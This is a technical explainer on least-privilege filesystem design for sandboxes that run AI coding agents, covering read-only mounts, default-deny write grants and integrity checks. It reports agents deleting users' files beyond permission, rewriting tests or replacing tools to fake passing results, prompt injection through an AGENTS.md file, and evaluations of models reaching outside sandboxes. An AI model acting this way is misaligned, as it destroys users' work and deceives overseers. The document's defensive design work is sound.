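# Least-Privilege Filesystem Design for Code-Execution Sandboxes

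## What does a sandbox's file policy control?

A code-execution sandbox is an environment that limits what a program, and every program it starts, can reach on a computer, whatever they try to do. People use sandboxes to run code that nobody has fully checked, such as a student's submission, a package from the internet, or commands that an AI model writes and runs. The sandbox's file policy is the set of rules that determine which files the code may read, which it may write, and which it may not see at all. Sandboxes usually also have rules about network connections and credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens), because a file policy alone does not prevent some serious harms.

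AI coding agents have made file policies more important. An agent here is a language model connected to a program that runs the model's commands, returns the results and repeats until the task ends. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 described a demonstrated attack. Among those 207 reports, 44% were about unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Public reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. But they give a fair picture of the failures, which are mostly ordinary reads, writes and deletions that the operating system lets any program perform on its user's behalf.

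### Files, names and paths

To open, change or delete a file, a process (a running program) makes a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which grants or refuses it. A file policy works only because ordinary programs have no other way to access files.

Linux stores a file separately from its name. The file consists of its contents and an inode, a record of facts such as its owner and permissions. A directory is a table that matches names to inodes. One file can have several names, known as hard links. According to *symlink(7)*, the Linux manual page on links, hard links are indistinguishable from the original, and a change made through one name shows up under all of them. A symbolic link is a small file that contains a path, so it points to a name rather than to the underlying file. It can point to a directory, a file on another disk, or a path where nothing exists.

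According to the manual page *unlink(2)*, deleting a file removes a name from a directory, and the system frees the file's space only when the last name is gone and no process still has the file open. Deletion normally requires write access to the directory that holds the name, but not to the file itself. A program with write access to a directory can therefore usually delete a file there that it has no permission to change, and then put a new file under the old name.

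The kernel resolves a path such as `/task/data/prices.csv` by starting at the root directory, `/`, and looking up one component at a time, checking that the process has permission to search each directory. A path without the leading slash starts from the process's current directory instead. If a component is a symbolic link, the kernel continues from the link's target, following at most 40 links per path according to the manual page *path_resolution(7)*. The same path can therefore lead to different files at different times. If somebody replaces `/out/figure.png` with a symbolic link to a file in a home directory, a program that opens `/out/figure.png` for writing normally changes the file in the home directory.

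Mounts determine which files appear in the directory tree and where. All accessible files on a Unix system sit in one tree under a single root. Mounting a filesystem attaches a store of files, on a disk or in memory, to a directory in that tree and hides the directory's earlier contents while the mount lasts. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second place, and *mount(8)* notes that the second place can be read-only while the original stays writable. Linux can also give a process a private set of mounts. A sandbox can use these features to build its own small tree, in which `/task/data` refers to a directory elsewhere on the machine and most of the machine's files have no path.

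### Why a program gets all of its user's access

Every Linux process has numbers that identify a user and one or more groups, and any process it starts inherits copies of them, as *credentials(7)* describes. When a process opens a file, the kernel compares these numbers with the file's owner and group. It then applies the owner's, the group's or everybody else's permissions, which specify whether reading, writing and executing are allowed. The check doesn't depend on which program is running or what the user wanted it for, so a text editor and a script downloaded a minute ago have the same access when the same user runs them. A process belonging to the superuser, root, traditionally passes every such check.

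The arrangement made sense when the main worry was one user reading another's files, but its weakness was already clear by 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the entity that receives permissions a principal, and the set of things it can directly access its domain. In the paper's first part, they consider a user who is responsible for valuable information but sometimes wants to use the computer for unrelated work. The user might sign in as a second principal with no access to the valuable files, so that an accident cannot affect them. A sandbox gives each job a similar second identity, usually with a much smaller domain.

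Without a file policy, an agent and everything it starts run with the user's full access. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling Rust software. A hostile build script in one of the project's dependencies reads the user's SSH key (a secret file for logging in to other machines) and alters the commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Nobody chose to give the script this access, which it inherited from the user through the agent and the build process. Of the incidents and attacks in the study, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

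### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and two of them matter most for a file policy. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. They add that if few programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses it.

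Fail-safe defaults is the rule to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system refuses access unless a rule grants it, a policy now commonly called default deny. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If a default-deny policy lacks a rule that a job needs, the job stops with a "permission denied" error, somebody complains, and the missing rule is added. If the policy instead allows everything except a list of forbidden paths, a forgotten entry causes no error. A credential file that should have been on the list stays readable, and the gap may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

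Agents make both principles harder to apply. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent's proper privileges depend on a request in ordinary language that can change from one minute to the next. Zhong and colleagues conclude that policies fixed in advance do not suit agent work. They found 41 reports in which a sandbox fitted the task badly, some because it blocked test suites or builds, others because it left the files inside it exposed. They also observe that repeated offers to rerun a blocked command without protection push people to turn the sandbox off.

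That objection is strong against a single policy for an assistant that works across someone's laptop all day, but weaker against a job whose inputs and results are known before it starts, because the task description already specifies most of the policy. Saltzer and Schroeder say that their principles "serve best as warnings" and are not absolute rules, so a departure from one is a reason to examine that part of the design more closely.

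The model should not enforce the file policy itself. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a checker correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Filters on the text of commands have a related weakness, because an agent can delete a file with `rm`, `find -delete`, a line of Python or in many other ways. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used agents that run on users' own machines. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Rules that the operating system enforces from outside the agent avoid this shared privilege level and apply to every process the agent starts.

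### Four sources of harm

An agent can delete files by mistake, without any attack. Willison (2025) reproduces a command that an agent ran on a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The final `~/` is easy to miss after three project folders, but it stands for the user's entire home directory. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into several reports of its GPT-5.6 model deleting files. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026), the model had most often tried to redefine `$HOME` (the setting that records where the home directory is) to create a temporary directory, and deleted the home directory by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access with no sandbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records one such case, in which an investor reportedly lost most of the files in a Mac home directory during a cleanup.

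File rules work best against errors of this kind, because a command cannot delete files that the sandbox doesn't let it change. They do little to prevent damage on another machine. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that, around the same time, a developer said GPT-5.6 had deleted an entire production database. If a database accepts commands over a network from anyone with the right password, the operator can protect it by keeping the password from the agent, giving the agent a read-only password, or blocking the connection. A file policy can help by hiding a file that contains the password, but not if the agent already has the password in memory.

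Hostile material can arrive as code, like the malicious build script, or as text. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or project file, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Zhong and colleagues count prompt injection as a cause in 21 of their reports. Agent extensions can carry both hostile code and hostile text, since they may bundle programs with instructions. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 finding of hundreds of malicious extensions.

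A sandbox's file and network rules depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which describes the sandbox in the company's Claude Code agent, explains that a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys without network limits, and could break out of the sandbox and gain network access without file limits. A file policy can keep a secret from a program entirely, but once the program legitimately needs to read data, preventing a leak requires control over every channel through which it could send them out. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this harder problem confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps sensitive credentials outside the sandbox, where a separate service checks each request to the code repository and attaches the real token.

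A model can also pursue the task in a way its user did not want. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that, faced with failing tests, changed the tests' assertions instead of repairing the program. Another agent, which had permission to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project code. Making the tests read-only stops a model from editing them directly, but the model can still read the expected answers and write a program that returns them, or invent the numbers in a results file. Network and credential rules do not catch these behaviours either. Someone has to check the work, preferably with tests that the sandboxed code could not read.

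A file policy also limits how much storage a program can use. A loop that writes log messages endlessly can fill a disk and stop every other job on the machine, a form of what Saltzer and Schroeder call denial of use. Some temporary directories are held in memory, where unlimited growth can bring down the whole machine. An enforced size cap prevents this. The cap covers the number of files as well as bytes, because many tiny files can use up a filesystem's inodes. A directory listing can understate usage, because a deleted file keeps its space while a process holds it open. Network rules help only when a program fills the disk by downloading.

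### What goes where

These harms are a reason to sort a sandbox's files by what the job needs to do with them. For example, a coding job might have to analyse 2 GB of data, pass a set of tests, and leave behind one results file and one figure. It would also need somewhere to put temporary files while it runs.

| Part of the sandbox | Path in the example | What the code may do | Size cap |
|---|---|---|---|
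| Read-only inputs | `/task/data` (2 GB) and `/task/tests` | Read | None needed |
| Output directory | `/out`, for one results file and one figure | Read and write | 20 MB, 16 files |
| Scratch space | `/tmp` | Read and write until the job ends | 512 MB, 10,000 files |
| Everything else | Programs and libraries; home directories, keys and other jobs' files | Read the programs and libraries; the rest is absent | None needed |

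Results can leave the sandbox only through the output directory, `/out`. After the job ends, the collector, a trusted program outside the sandbox, checks `/out` and copies the results. The scratch space holds the temporary files that compilers and data tools routinely need, and the system deletes its contents when the job ends. The size caps on these two areas limit the job's files to a combined 532 MB.

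Access to everything else depends on whether the job has to read it. A Python program needs the Python interpreter and its libraries, so the sandbox includes them as read-only. The job doesn't need anybody's home directory, so the sandbox leaves it out. Leaving files out protects them better than refusing to open them, because even file names can reveal information.

Common defaults for coding agents set the boundary around the whole working directory. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default for Codex in which the network is off and the operating system limits what the agent can touch, typically to the current workspace. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading and writing in the current working directory and blocks changes to files outside it. This suits a programmer who wants the agent to edit the project, and it would have protected the home directory from the stray `~/`,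 but not `tests/`, which was in the same command. The example job can write only to paths it has a stated reason to change, so a command to delete `/task/tests` fails with a read-only filesystem error.

The job can still ruin its own results, but its inputs stay intact, so it can be run again. The data are more exposed than the tests because any package the job loads can read all 2 GB of `/task/data` and, with an open network connection, could send them anywhere. If the network is closed, a hostile package could still leak records by hiding them in the figure written to `/out`. The 20 MB cap limits that leak to about 1% of the data by size, or somewhat more if the package compresses the records first.

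## Why grant write access path by path instead of by default?

The example job's policy lets the code write to `/out` and `/tmp` and refuses every other write. The alternative is to let the job write wherever its user can, except to a list of protected paths. There are three arguments for granting access path by path instead. First, nobody can list in advance every write that would cause harm. Second, by the reasoning behind fail-safe defaults, a missing write grant (a rule that makes one path writable) causes an error, while a surplus one does not. Third, a run can damage only the files it can write, so narrower grants limit the possible damage. These arguments are broadly right, but each has exceptions that affect how an operator should apply it.

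### Harmful writes that nobody would list

Anyone writing protection rules would think to cover the home directory, and such a rule would have stopped the stray `~/` in the deletion command that Willison reproduced. According to Docker, which has its own agent sandboxes to promote, the Reddit user u/LovesWorkin first reported that case on 8 December 2025. Docker dates an earlier case to 21 October 2025, when the developer Mike Wolak filed issue #10077 in Claude Code's GitHub bug tracker about a deletion that began at the root directory of an Ubuntu system. The logs contained thousands of "permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, while every file the user owned was gone. Unix permissions had protected the operating system, which anyone can reinstall, but not the user's work. Yurukusa, in *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory*, gives the command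 in the same issue as `rm -rf ~/`, so the two accounts differ on where the deletion started, though both describe the loss of the user's files.

Other deletions are harder to anticipate. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, describes two. In April 2026, an agent moved files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder, destroying 1,500 files and 50 GB of data (issue #49129). In the other case, `rm -rf` followed an NTFS junction, a Windows link from one directory to another, and erased a user's entire profile directory (issue #36339). Path grants would have prevented the second loss, because the agent didn't need to change anything in the profile. They would not have prevented the first if the agent had a legitimate reason to write to the parent folder. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, and yurukusa builds tools to prevent such deletions. They show that these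 mistakes happen but not how often.

A reviewer can read ordinary software and work out which files it changes, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent offers no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes many programs as it goes. The writes a job needs are therefore also uncertain, but they are far fewer than the possible harmful ones, and running the job reveals most of the needed writes that the author missed. The claim that nobody can list every harmful write is weakest for a machine built for a single job, where the author knows every file and may be able to name everything worth protecting.

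### Two policies and a forgotten path

Suppose the tests in the example compare the program's answers with correct values stored in `/task/expected`, the plotting library keeps a font cache in `/var/cache/fonts`, and the policy's author forgot about both directories. The outcome depends on whether the policy lists the writable paths or the read-only ones.

| Forgotten path | Policy: write anywhere except listed paths | Policy: write nowhere except listed paths |
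|---|---|---|
| `/task/expected`, which the job should not change | The code can replace the correct values with its own answers, and the tests pass | The write fails with a read-only filesystem error |
| `/var/cache/fonts`, which the plotting library tries to change | The write succeeds and the job finishes | The write fails, and the job may stop before it draws the figure |

Allowing writes by default works better for the font cache. Under default deny, the run fails, and the policy's author can then add a grant or, more simply, tell the library to keep its cache in `/tmp`. Allowing writes by default does much worse with `/task/expected`, because a job that overwrites it finishes normally and leaves a results file that has passed its tests. Nothing prompts anyone to look at the policy again, and the false result can mislead everyone who uses it, which is worse than losing some time to a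 failed run.

A missing grant is sometimes less visible than this comparison suggests. A library that cannot save its cache may ignore the error and rebuild the cache on every run, so the only symptom is a slower job. An agent usually sees the error before any person does, and it may try a different path or skip the failed step. An error also may not stop the command that caused it. In Wolak's case, the system refused thousands of deletions, and `rm` continued to the next file each time. A refusal protects the path it applies to, but the command can still damage everything else it has permission to write. The operator of an unattended job therefore needs a record of refused writes, and should treat a missing results file as a failure even if the program reported success.

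People usually discover an unneeded write grant, if at all, through the damage it allows. According to Docker, u/LovesWorkin lost everything in the home directory, including the Keychain, where the Mac stores passwords. Claude Code and other applications could no longer sign in. The loss was obvious, but nobody could recover the files. An altered test or a changed number in a data file might never be noticed.

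### Broken tools and unread approvals

Strict rules do break tools. Zhong and colleagues' reports include blocked builds and test suites. Compilers, package managers and test programs write caches, lock files and logs in places their users don't know about. The author of a fixed nightly job finds the paths missing from the rules in the first few runs, but an assistant that moves between projects keeps running into new refusals.

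Most products deal with this by letting the agent ask for more access. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks writes outside the project by default. When the agent needs another path, the user sees the privilege it requests and its stated reason. The agent cannot request write access to `.git`, the folder that holds a project's version history, because files there can later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its own engineers, who can approve a Codex action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

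The worry that people will approve requests without reading them applies mainly to systems that ask about each command, because path rules settle most of those questions in advance. Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue and describes it as a result of Claude Code's original design, which asked permission before most commands and changes. In the company's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of prompts by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside the boundary. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

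Even a careful user can approve a destructive command. Wolak had left Claude Code's permission prompts on. According to Docker, the permission system failed to detect how destructively the command would expand before the user approved it. A request for write access to a named directory is easier to judge than a line of shell code, because the user only has to consider what would happen if the agent ruined that directory.

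OpenAI also uses an automatic reviewer to reduce interruptions. This second AI agent receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve low-risk requests, or riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. This makes approvals faster but lets a fallible model grant exceptions to the policy. That is less risky than having a model enforce the whole policy, because the operating system still blocks unapproved actions. The example job needs no approval procedure. It runs unattended, so a refused write should remain refused until the author changes the policy for the next run.

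People can also avoid permission prompts by granting too much access at once. One line in OpenAI's sample configuration makes `~/development` writable, including every project a programmer keeps there. This may be reasonable for someone who switches between projects all day, but a mistaken deletion during work on one project could destroy all the others. Default deny would not prevent this, because the user had granted the access.

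### How well instructions hold

Telling an agent which files to leave alone is much simpler than granting write access path by path, but it does not block the agent from changing them. Zed accepts that instructions are often enough, since current models follow them fairly well. However, shortly after Anthropic launched its Claude Cowork agent in January 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to organise a family member's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. That permission was as narrow as a good write grant, but it was only an instruction. As Docker recounts the case, the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, somewhere between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The deletion bypassed the Trash, and Davidov recovered the pictures only because Apple's iCloud service keeps deleted files for 30 days. Yurukusa describes another user who lost three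 days of work to an action forbidden in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code.

Instructions are an even weaker safeguard when an agent reads hostile text. In Zed's example, a programmer asks an agent to review someone else's proposed change to a project. The change updates AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents, to tell the agent to send a secret key to the attacker's server. The agent then has to work out which of two sets of instructions to obey.

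*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox in 39% of cases in an Anthropic evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Access to Mythos 5.2 is restricted, but it shares its underlying model with the widely available Fable 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). This is a large improvement within one family of models, but an operator who relied on the model to stay inside the sandbox would have had very different protection depending on the version, whereas a read-only directory gives the same protection with any of them.

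A separate Anthropic evaluation, Siren, looks more closely at what leads a model to reach outside its sandbox. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish, such as a password, a file or a simulated internet service. Nothing in the task told the model that it could leave. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that Anthropic counted three things separately: reaching or trying to reach outside, using what was there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation. The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios but used what they found without authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%. For Mythos 5, the rate of unauthorised use was 25.8%.

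Each model was 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its limits. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A 2% rate still means 34 crossings in 1,700 scenarios, and if each attempt were independent, a roughly even chance of at least one crossing in 35 such scenarios. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and added an automatic check on each command. With all of these measures together, models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios.

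Other sentences in the instructions also mattered. Faisal reports that in five of the six models, the rate of reaching outside fell by 23 to 26 percentage points when Anthropic removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 points. An operator might well write "search thoroughly" to get better work without realising that it also makes the agent more likely to look where it shouldn't. Christodorescu and colleagues call the guarantee from training a model "inherently conditional and statistical", and the Siren results show how much the conditions can matter.

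Every sandbox in the test had a deliberate hole, so the test did not compare instructions with an intact boundary. It therefore cannot support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall". 杨 reports that Anthropic was more cautious, saying that these measures do not replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its weaknesses. Anthropic ran the faulty sandboxes inside a second, hardened one.

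The rates do not predict how often models leave sandboxes in normal use. They could be too high, because the scenarios were deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. They could also be too low if models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in separate audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. These problems make the size of the improvement from 39% to 3.1% less certain.

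### Why matching command text is not enough

Another alternative is to check each command before it runs and reject the dangerous ones. Zed's editor has long supported such rules, and the company uses one to explain why it added a sandbox. A rule that bans every command matching `git .*` is meant to keep an agent from altering the `.git` folder. But the agent can achieve the same effect with different text by putting the command inside `bash -c`, storing part of it in a variable, writing a small script that calls Git, or changing the files with Python.

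Text matching can fail even when an agent isn't trying to evade it. In issue #12637, filed on 28 November 2025 and also described by Docker, Claude Code had accidentally created a directory named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. Before running the command, the shell replaced `~` with the path of the user's home directory, so `rm` deleted that instead. A filter could reject this pattern once somebody had thought of it, but in issue #49129 the harm came from combining two ordinary steps, moving some files and deleting a folder. Whether the deletion was safe depended on where the files were at that moment, which the text of the command didn't show.

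Text rules can also block harmless work. Banning `rm -rf` would stop the example job from clearing old build files out of `/tmp`. A file policy avoids both problems because the kernel applies it when a program tries to change a file or directory, after the shell has expanded every abbreviation. If the directory holding the example's tests is read-only, the kernel blocks their deletion whatever command the code uses.

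Command rules are still useful where file rules cannot help. OpenAI lets Codex run certain commands outside the sandbox without approval, including `gh pr view`, which displays proposed code changes on GitHub, and `kubectl get`, which lists what is running on a group of servers. Both contact remote systems, where a local file policy has no effect, and only the listed commands are exempt. OpenAI also blocks certain dangerous commands or requires approval for them. Zed judges that such rules work well as guidance for a well-behaved agent but fail against even a moderately sophisticated attacker.

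### Damage limits and disposable machines

Both writable areas in the example start empty, so the worst direct damage a command can do to files is to destroy the job's own work. If write access were granted by default, a command could destroy every file the user can change, except those the policy's author remembered to list. Granting access path by path does not prevent actions over a network, leaks of data the job can read, or harm from a file the job writes and another program later runs. It also limits file damage only if the sandbox has no flaw that lets code escape.

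A disposable virtual machine also limits damage, which can make path rules seem unnecessary. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel and disk. Docker's product runs each agent in a small one, where the developer's real home directory doesn't exist. If the agent runs `rm -rf ~/`, the developer can throw the machine away and start another. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code similarly gives each session full access to an isolated cloud server.

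This argument is correct for some jobs, such as testing whether an unfamiliar package installs without errors. Suppose the machine contains only copies of files and no passwords, its network is closed, and the operator keeps only a record of whether the installation finished. Rules about which directories the package can write to would then add work and protect almost nothing. The outer machine already denies access to the host's files by default, since none of them are present unless somebody puts them there.

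Shared folders weaken the argument. A coding agent is useful mainly because it works on the developer's project, and Docker's sandbox makes the chosen project directory available inside the virtual machine. If this is the original directory and not a copy, deleting it inside the machine also deletes it outside. Docker answers that the developer can restore the project from its source repository, the stored history of the code, but this recovers only changes already saved there. yurukusa lists a case in which an agent erased a project folder, including all the source code the user had not yet uploaded (issue #37331).

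Docker's own product includes path rules for this reason. A developer can share a folder as read-only, so `rm -rf` fails however the agent writes the command, or give the agent a separate working copy of the project and review the changes before merging them. The product also blocks sharing of common credential locations, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, by default. This blocklist would miss a password file stored under an unusual name, but it is useful as a second check on the folders a developer chooses to share, since anything not shared is absent from the sandbox.

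Keeping the results creates a different problem, because somebody will rely on the results file and figure that the example job has to return. If the whole virtual machine is writable, the code can change the expected answers, run the tests and report that everything passed. It could also remove awkward rows from its copy of the data before calculating the result. Neither change would harm the host or the original files, but when the operator discards the machine, the altered tests and data disappear with it and the false result remains. The operator can check the tests by running them again elsewhere on a fresh copy. Changed data are harder to catch that way, because a results file calculated from 1.9 GB of prices can look just like one calculated from all 2 GB. Making `/task/data` read-only inside the disposable machine prevents the code from altering that copy.

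## How are inputs made read-only?

The simplest way to protect a file on Linux is to remove its write permission with a command like `chmod a-w prices.csv`. This prevents many accidents, but a program running as the file's owner can restore the permission with another `chmod`, and a program running as root can usually write to the file anyway. Programs in containers, which are isolated environments that share the host machine's kernel, often run as root because Docker uses root unless the operator or the image's author chooses another user.

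Giving an input file to a different user doesn't protect it if the job can write to the directory that contains it. Suppose the example job can read `/task/data/prices.csv` but doesn't own it. If the job can write to `/task/data`, it can rename the file to `prices.old` and save its own `prices.csv`, because renaming, like deletion, changes the directory and not the file. Removing write access to `/task/data` isn't enough if the job can still write to `/task`, because it can rename the whole `data` directory and create a new one. Directories such as `/tmp` usually have an extra permission, the sticky bit, that stops users from renaming or deleting each other's files, but few project directories have it.

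Permission bits are therefore enough only if another user owns the inputs and controls every directory above them, and the job cannot become root. Some systems rely on separate users. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a task format from the AI evaluation organisation METR that runs scoring code in the agent's own container and separates the two by Unix user. But an operator who sets the wrong owner on one directory sees no error, so a mechanism that applies one rule to the whole tree is safer.

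### Read-only mounts

The kernel refuses to create, change, rename or delete any file through a read-only bind mount, regardless of who owns the file. This applies even to root, unless it also has the privilege to change mounts, which a sandbox should withhold. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, containers can write to bind mounts by default unless the operator adds the `readonly` or `ro` option.

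If `/task/data` is a mount, the job cannot rename it, because Linux does not allow programs to rename a directory that has something mounted on it. But a job that can write to `/` could still rename the parent directory, `/task`, with the mount inside, and create a new `/task/data` containing different prices. Read-only inputs therefore also need a read-only root directory.

In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the `readOnlyRootFilesystem` setting makes a container's root filesystem read-only. *Mounting the root filesystem as read-only*, from the software company Progress, describes its use in one product. The product's root is writable by default. When the operator turns the setting on, the container gets separate temporary volumes for the server's files, the home directory and temporary files. The setting protects the programs and libraries in the root but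 not these volumes, because each mount has its own read-only flag.

Protecting programs matters even when the container is disposable. Houlamy and colleagues cite an attack in which an agent replaced a download utility. The task's test setup later ran the replacement, which installed an altered test runner that reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. A read-only root would have kept the original utility in place. The agent might still have put a program with the same name in a writable directory, so the test setup should also call its tools by their full paths.

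### Writable routes around a read-only mount

A read-only flag applies only to its own mount, so the same file can still be writable through another path. One of Docker's examples mounts a directory twice, as writable at `/app` and as read-only at `/app2`, and anything created in `/app` also appears in `/app2`. The overlap is harder to notice when an operator mounts a project folder as writable at `/work` and its `data` subfolder as read-only at `/task/data`. The job then can't change `/task/data/prices.csv`, but it can change `/work/data/prices.csv`, which is the same file.

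A hard link can have the same effect. Linux does not allow hard links between mounts, so the job cannot create one from a read-only mount to a writable mount. But some package managers use hard links to save space and may have created one before the job started. Programs outside the sandbox can also change the original directory while the job is reading it. The operator should therefore keep the inputs in a directory that no write grant covers and that nobody edits during the run.

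A read-only mount can also leave filesystems mounted beneath it writable. Kubernetes (2024) gives the example of a host with a writable network drive at `/mnt/my-nfs-server`. If the operator mounts `/mnt` read-only in a container, the container cannot write to `/mnt` itself but can still write to the drive. Similarly, if someone had attached a second disk inside the example's data directory to hold old prices, the job could change everything on that disk.

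Linux 5.12 added a way to make a mount and everything mounted below it read-only in one operation. Docker and Kubernetes both support this, but with different defaults.

| Setting | Mounts beneath the read-only one | If the kernel or container software is too old |
|---|---|---|
| Docker: `readonly` alone | Read-only | They stay writable |
| Docker: `readonly` and `bind-recursive=readonly` | Read-only | Docker reports an error |
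| Kubernetes: `readOnly: true` alone | Writable if they are writable on the host | No difference |
| Kubernetes: with `recursiveReadOnly: IfPossible` | Read-only | They stay writable, and a status field records this |
| Kubernetes: with `recursiveReadOnly: Enabled` | Read-only | Kubernetes stops the job and reports an error |

An unattended job should use one of the two settings that fail closed, meaning that the system returns an error and refuses to run the job when it cannot enforce the rule. *KEP-3857*, the Kubernetes design document for the feature, explains that the weaker default remains for compatibility and lists this as a risk with no mitigation. It also warns that rolling the central Kubernetes server back to an older version drops the setting and makes the mounts writable.

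Docker's recursive options work only with the longer `--mount` form of the command, not with `-v`. Docker also ignores the `:ro` suffix for services, which are managed groups of containers. If a job needs nothing from the mounts beneath its inputs, `bind-recursive=disabled` leaves them out of the container, which is simpler than protecting them.

### Disk images and virtual disks

A read-only mount shows the original directory's current contents, even if they have changed since it was mounted. To keep the contents from changing, an operator can pack the inputs into a disk image, a single file that holds a complete filesystem. Some image formats, such as SquashFS, don't support changes, so every mount is read-only. But anyone who can write to the image file, or to the disk that holds it, can still alter its contents.

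dm-verity is a Linux kernel feature that detects such changes, and Android uses it to protect its system software. Before the job runs, the operator's tools divide the image into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and calculate a hash of each one. A hash is a short number that almost certainly changes if the data change. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash takes 32 bytes, so one block has room for the hashes of 128 data blocks. The tools then hash these blocks of hashes in the same way, and repeat the process until a single root hash remains. The example's 2 GB of data fill about 488,000 blocks, which need 3,815 blocks of hashes, then 30, then one. All the hashes together take up about 16 MB, or less than 1% of the size of the data.

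When the job reads a block from a dm-verity device, the kernel hashes the block and checks the result against the stored hashes, up to the root hash if necessary. A mismatch normally causes a read error, so the job gets either the data that the operator hashed or an error, no matter who altered the disk or how. The root hash must come from a place that an attacker cannot change, because someone who could replace both the image and the root hash could make them match. dm-verity doesn't detect damage to a file that the job never reads, or errors that were already in the data when the operator packed them.

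dm-verity provides more protection than the example job needs if the job's inputs are on a local disk that no other job can write to. A read-only mount is enough there, perhaps with a hash comparison after the run. dm-verity is more useful when many machines download the same image or read it from shared storage.

An operator who runs the job in a virtual machine can also attach the inputs as a read-only virtual disk. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, then rejects every write. Neither root inside the machine nor code that has taken over its kernel can change this without escaping to the host. But this protects only the disk's contents. Root can still mount another directory over `/task/data`, so that a program reading `/task/data/prices.csv` gets altered prices. If the results have to come from the real data, the job also needs to run without the privilege to change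 mounts.

### Tools that write beside their inputs

Some tools write files next to the ones they read. Python saves compiled versions of modules in a `__pycache__` directory beside the source code, and the test runner pytest keeps a cache in the project folder. Both keep working if those writes fail, but other tools stop. A setting can often send the files elsewhere, as `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX=/tmp/pycache` does for Python.

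If there is no such setting, the operator can place a copy-on-write layer over the inputs. The job reads each original file until it changes that file. The layer then stores the changed copy, and the job sees that copy from then on. If the job deletes a file, the layer records the deletion and hides the original. The layer is writable, so it needs its own size cap. In OverlayFS, the standard Linux version, changing one byte normally copies the whole file, so a small edit to a 2 GB data file would need 2 GB of space.

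*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that captures the file changes made by agent-run commands. By default, a supervising process intercepts a command's file requests, redirects writes to a separate directory, and merges the original and redirected files when the command lists a directory. This needs neither root nor a private set of mounts. Sandlock can also use BranchFS, a copy-on-write filesystem, which avoids the delay of sending each request to the supervisor. A command that reaches BranchFS's optional storage quota gets a "no space left" error.

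When the command ends, Sandlock can commit the captured changes to the original directory, discard them, or keep them separately for inspection. A dry run lets the user preview the changes first. For inputs, the operator should normally discard the changes. Keeping them is useful for finding out what a tool writes, but committing them would defeat the purpose of the layer. For example, if the job replaced the correct answers in its view of `/task/expected`, a commit would copy the false answers over the originals.

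Even with discarding, the operator has to run the tests again on the originals, as with a disposable virtual machine. Discarding also cannot undo anything the job did over a network. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back outgoing web requests until the user commits the changes, but Sandlock does not do this yet. They report that Sandlock passed ten checks of its access rules and resource limits, but none of them tested whether discarding leaves the original files unchanged.

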